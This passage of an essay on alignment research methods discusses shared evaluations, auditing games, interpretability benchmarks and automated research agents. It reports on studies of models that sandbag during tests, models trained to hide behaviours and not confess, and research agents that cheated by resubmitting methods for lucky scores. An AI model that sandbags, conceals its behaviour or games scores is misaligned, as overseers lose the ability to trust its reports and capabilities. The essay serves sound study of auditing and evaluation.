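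Joey, a commenter familiar with AIM, the charity's incubator, thought projects still ran too long. If six charities started together, he would expect to do far more good by closing the weakest two after two years and moving their staff and money to the best two. That would be about double AIM's actual closure rate. The writer replied that money is easier to move to a better project than people are, since the best charities can already attract excellent staff. A funder might therefore be right to stop funding a project while its founder is right to look for money elsewhere.

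The same can happen in alignment, and perhaps did when MIRI stopped funding agent foundations and Demski carried on. A forum that gave him credit only for quitting would encourage him to quit even if continuing were the better choice. It would be safer to reward people for saying in advance what would change their minds and then acting on it, which would sometimes mean praising a team for continuing.

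## Shared tests and outside judges

A team that promises to stop after a bad result still has to choose the test. If the people who built a method choose it, a good result is weak evidence even when everybody is honest. Suppose Karl's lie detector is useless, but he can think of ten reasonable tests, and it has a one-in-ten chance of passing each by luck. If he tries all ten, it has about a 65 per cent chance of passing at least one. He may sincerely believe that any test it passed was the fairest and that something was wrong with the others.

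Karl also knows his own method much better than the alternatives. If he spends three months adjusting the detector and an afternoon setting up the baseline, the comparison partly measures how much time he spent on each.

A shared evaluation puts rival methods through the same test under the same conditions. Whoever runs it sets up every method, including the simple baselines, with equal care, and people with no commitment to any of the methods score the results. Alignment researchers have recently built several tests that meet some of these requirements.

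### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a flaw, and a second team that doesn't know the flaw tries to find it. Researchers can then check the second team's methods against a known answer, which alignment research usually lacks. Sam Marks and colleagues ran a blinded auditing game in 2025, and others have since built on it.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that hide how capable they are during a test. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some that underperformed on purpose and some that were harmless, so the blue team could not succeed by accusing every model. The blue team had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then another 80 when it could also train them.

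A referee enforced the rules, and everyone knew beforehand what counted as a win. The blue team had to report at least 90 per cent confidence that a model was hiding something for every model that was, and no more than 50 per cent for any harmless one. It also had to support each accusation with evidence that the referee could follow. It classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second.

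Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time, so one game can't show how good any technique is. Taylor and colleagues make the same point, noting that they had few models and only one blue team. After the game, when everyone knew the answers, they tried more techniques, including SAEs, and some looked promising. They warned that this was not strong evidence that the blue team could have won with them, whereas Karl's supporters would probably have reported only the promising results.

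In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the game repeatable by using an AI agent as the auditor. They trained an open model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. Combining two ways of instilling each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess gave them 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, or 896 times per set, and finished every investigation with ten guesses.

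With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the hidden behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time. The three best tools, which had a second model write many varied prompts, raised the success rate to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent. SAEs gave little benefit on any kind of model. A steering tool meant to make the models more honest lowered the rate to 22.3 per cent.

Marks, one of the paper's authors, had built tools with SAEs and defended them after DeepMind's probing experiment. A poor result for SAEs is more convincing from someone who would have liked a better one. But the paper's experiment used one agent and one way of presenting the SAE's latents to it, so a supporter could still argue that a better auditor would learn more from them.

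Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools did well when tested alone but did not help the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, and sometimes it couldn't tell useful output from noise or didn't turn good evidence into a correct guess. Tool builders naturally test their tools alone because it is quicker. Sheshadri and colleagues did this while designing their tools, and they had to run the full game to learn which ones helped.

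Average scores can mislead too. When the agent could read reports from Petri, an automated auditing program, its overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9 per cent. Yet it recognised models that defer too much to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 using chat alone. Its score for a hidden concern with animal welfare fell from 60 to 37 when it had the reports. A lab that kept only the tools with the best averages would discard Petri and miss more of the models that defer too much to users.

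The ranking also depended on how the models had acquired their flaws. The best tool reached 86.6 per cent on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and gone through the stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which group a naturally misaligned model would resemble.

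### Two benchmarks for interpretability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that anyone can apply. Researchers published two such benchmarks for interpretability methods in early 2025, while many teams were still working on SAEs.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared a dozen or so methods on 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma models. In the detection task, a method has to recognise passages that contain a concept. In the steering task, it has to make the model work the concept into its answer to an unrelated request. A language model scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), for following the request (r) and for fluency (f). The overall score is

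3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

An answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and an answer with a zero on any of the three gets 0. So a method can't do well by producing fluent text that leaves out the concept, or by repeating the concept without addressing the request.

| Method | Detection (1 is perfect) | Steering (2 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method from Wu and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.54 |
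| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| SAE | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE, with latents chosen using labelled examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Counting words | 0.91 | not tested |

Counting words detected concepts nearly as well as the best methods did. A language model had written the passages, and their vocabulary revealed the concepts, so this half of the benchmark is weak evidence about which method is best for understanding a model. The steering results are more informative, because the gaps are large and the simplest method did best.

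Wu and colleagues had a stake in the outcome, since they had invented ReFT-r1. They reported that it beat the other interpretability methods at steering but lost to prompting. They also said the SAEs' poor scores were at least partly due to bad labels. These were automatically generated descriptions of what each latent stood for, and they often picked out particular words and missed more abstract ideas.

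SAE researchers followed this up. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that if researchers choose latents that strongly affect the model's output, then at one layer SAEs do better than other methods of altering activations, and at another they reach about 91 per cent of the best method's score. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled latents using topic-tagged posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Their SAEs came close to a common form of fine-tuning but still did worse than prompting. However, the researchers kept only the 50 best matches between latents and labels, so they tested mainly concepts that suited SAEs.

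Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that prompting may be an unfair comparison, because developers train these models to follow instructions. Whether it is unfair depends on what the method is for. Prompting is the better choice if the goal is only to make the model mention baseball, but it can't show whether a latent really stands for baseball, so researchers who want to check that can ignore the prompting row of the table.

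The two sides disagree about much less after these replies. AxBench's main result for steering, that prompting works best, still stands. The remaining dispute is over how far behind SAEs are when people choose the latents well. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) have since tried to predict from an SAE's weights which latents will be easy to steer with.

The second benchmark, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), mainly compares SAEs with one another. Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 SAEs of seven types on eight measures. SAEs that reconstructed activations better did not reliably do better on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than some other types but did best on five of the eight measures. Simple baselines beat SAEs on several tasks. Karvonen and colleagues did not combine the measures into one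 score, because any choice of weights would have been arbitrary.

Fourteen months later, Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, checked whether its measures worked. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. At some settings, scores on these two measures fell as an SAE was trained for longer, as if training made it worse. Both were among the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs had come first.

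Chanin also trained four similar SAEs three times each, changing only the random starting point. On several measures, a different design scored best in each of the three repeats. A team that ran the benchmark once could have spent months building on a design that had won by chance. The most reliable measure used 113 datasets, compared with five in an older version, but even it did not separate similar SAEs well.

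No team seems to have dropped SAEs because of either benchmark alone. The clearest influence was at DeepMind, where Smith and colleagues gave AxBench's steering results as one of their reasons for making SAEs a lower priority. Other researchers responded to AxBench by trying to improve SAEs' results on it. Some of them may be attached to SAEs, but Wu and colleagues had said that better labels might help, so it was reasonable to try improving the labels.

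### When opponents design the test together

After seeing the result of DeepMind's probing experiment, Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might have lost. The objection would have been more useful before the experiment. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and say in advance what each result would mean. This makes it harder for either side to dismiss the test as unfair, and gives both a reason to look for faults in it while they can still be fixed.

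The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 experts and generalist forecasters who disagreed about how much danger AI poses to humanity in the next century. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that their views changed very little.

People can respond perfectly to evidence and still disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, so the disagreement need not come from stubbornness. Nobody can wait until 2100 for the answer, so the two sides have to agree on an earlier sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Dana puts the chance at 25 per cent and Tom puts it at 1 per cent. They agree on something to check in 2030, and agree that a worrying result is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is if none is. If the result is worrying, Dana should move to 40 per cent and Tom to about 2 per cent. The gap between them would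 grow from 24 percentage points to about 38, even though the test was fair and both of them followed it.

To reach Dana's starting point, Tom would need to see a result that is 33 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. It is hard to think of an experiment on today's models that both would describe that way.

Part of the disagreement may be about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that some sceptics see a real chance of a catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. Evidence about how quickly AI is improving might do more to bring them closer to the worried side than evidence about whether it could ever be dangerous.

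Adversarial collaboration looks more promising for disputes about methods. Marks and the DeepMind team could agree on a set of models with hidden flaws, a time limit and a simple rival tool, and have a result in a few months. They might still disagree about the future of interpretability. MIRI's leaders and critics would find it harder to agree on a test, because their dispute is mostly about systems that don't exist yet.

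### AI agents that compare methods

Setting up a rival's method properly can take months, and few researchers want to spend that long helping a competitor. AI agents could make this much easier. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for ways to reduce ten known faults in language models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs.

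Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each fault. An agent proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result, so it couldn't change its explanation to fit the score. It then trained a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks for that fault, and rejected the method if the model had clearly got worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents could read each other's results and build on them for up to 48 hours.

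For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on proposals and produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault and learned from each result. Choosing the best of many noisy scores also overstates how good the winner is. If 150 methods were equally good and luck typically moved each score by 2 points, the top one would look about 5 points better than it was.

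Chen and colleagues' comparison of two groups of 30 runs matters more for attachment. In one group, the agents started from a researcher's idea, which they had to give a fair trial but could abandon if something else clearly worked better. In the other, they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. When working on two of the faults, the agents also switched from one kind of training to another once the second scored higher, and they had no reputation to protect or grant that depended on the first.

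Chen and colleagues estimate that the agents are also cheaper than researchers, at about $4 an hour compared with $150. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130 in model fees, not counting the computers that train the models. At that price, a funder could test a dozen rival methods before choosing one, and Karl could not argue that nobody had time to try the alternatives.

But 98 per cent of the agents' proposals for reducing agreement with users' mistaken beliefs used the same basic approach, and the figure for power-seeking was 95 per cent. Chen and colleagues think the published literature drove this. If human researchers have published mostly on their favourite method, agents that read those papers will probably favour it too. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that a judge model rated as novel enough, the winning method did much better on power-seeking in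 a separate audit, but worse on agreement with mistaken beliefs.

Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, much as Karl did with his ten tests. The monitors were less independent than they could have been, because they ran on Claude models too.

Chen and colleagues say their results apply only to faults that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. They didn't check whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, and the methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured. They add that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have produced better ideas. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the rest of alignment research, where people can't easily check the work. There, agents could produce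 convincing results with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and developers would wrongly believe they had succeeded.

Easy comparison of methods should therefore weaken attachment most in disputes where failure was already fairly visible. Researchers can use it to find out which of a dozen methods best reduces flattery, but not to settle whether anyone should continue with agent foundations. People still choose the benchmarks, too, and a researcher who can no longer defend a favourite method directly may argue for a benchmark that suits it.

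### When the score becomes the target

The main objection to shared tests is that researchers start working for the score. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives a clear example, using artificial data in which the true concepts were known. One type of SAE improved its reconstruction score by exploiting noise in the data, without learning the concepts. A funder paying for better reconstruction would have rewarded that improvement.

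A shared test can also draw funding away from work it doesn't cover. *AuditBench*, for example, can't be used to score a theory of how agents should reason about themselves, and a busy funder may treat the lack of a score as a low score. It would be safer to use a shared test only to choose between methods that claim to do the same job, and to decide separately how much to spend on work that no test covers yet.

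Early tests can also push researchers towards questions that somebody already knows how to score. Jack Lindsey, who supervised the project on the "Assistant" character, prefers to validate research late.

A harsher criticism is that researchers choose a proxy task because today's models make it measurable, improve their results on it, and never return to the problem it was supposed to represent. Wentworth's Bob could spend his whole career this way, even if all his results were real.

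DeepMind's interpretability team can answer the claim that researchers would be freer without proxy tasks by pointing out that it worked without them in 2024 and still ended up pursuing better reconstruction scores. But the team may still fail to notice when a proxy task stops representing the problem. Lindsey's approach has a similar weakness, because researchers who plan to validate late can keep postponing validation.

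Chen and colleagues tested a partial remedy by hiding one benchmark for each fault from the agents. On all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark. When agents worked to improve only a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over to other tests. Using several different tests and keeping one secret therefore seems to give some protection against agents improving only the score. The protection is much weaker if all the tests share a flaw, for example if a model can recognise every one of them as a test.
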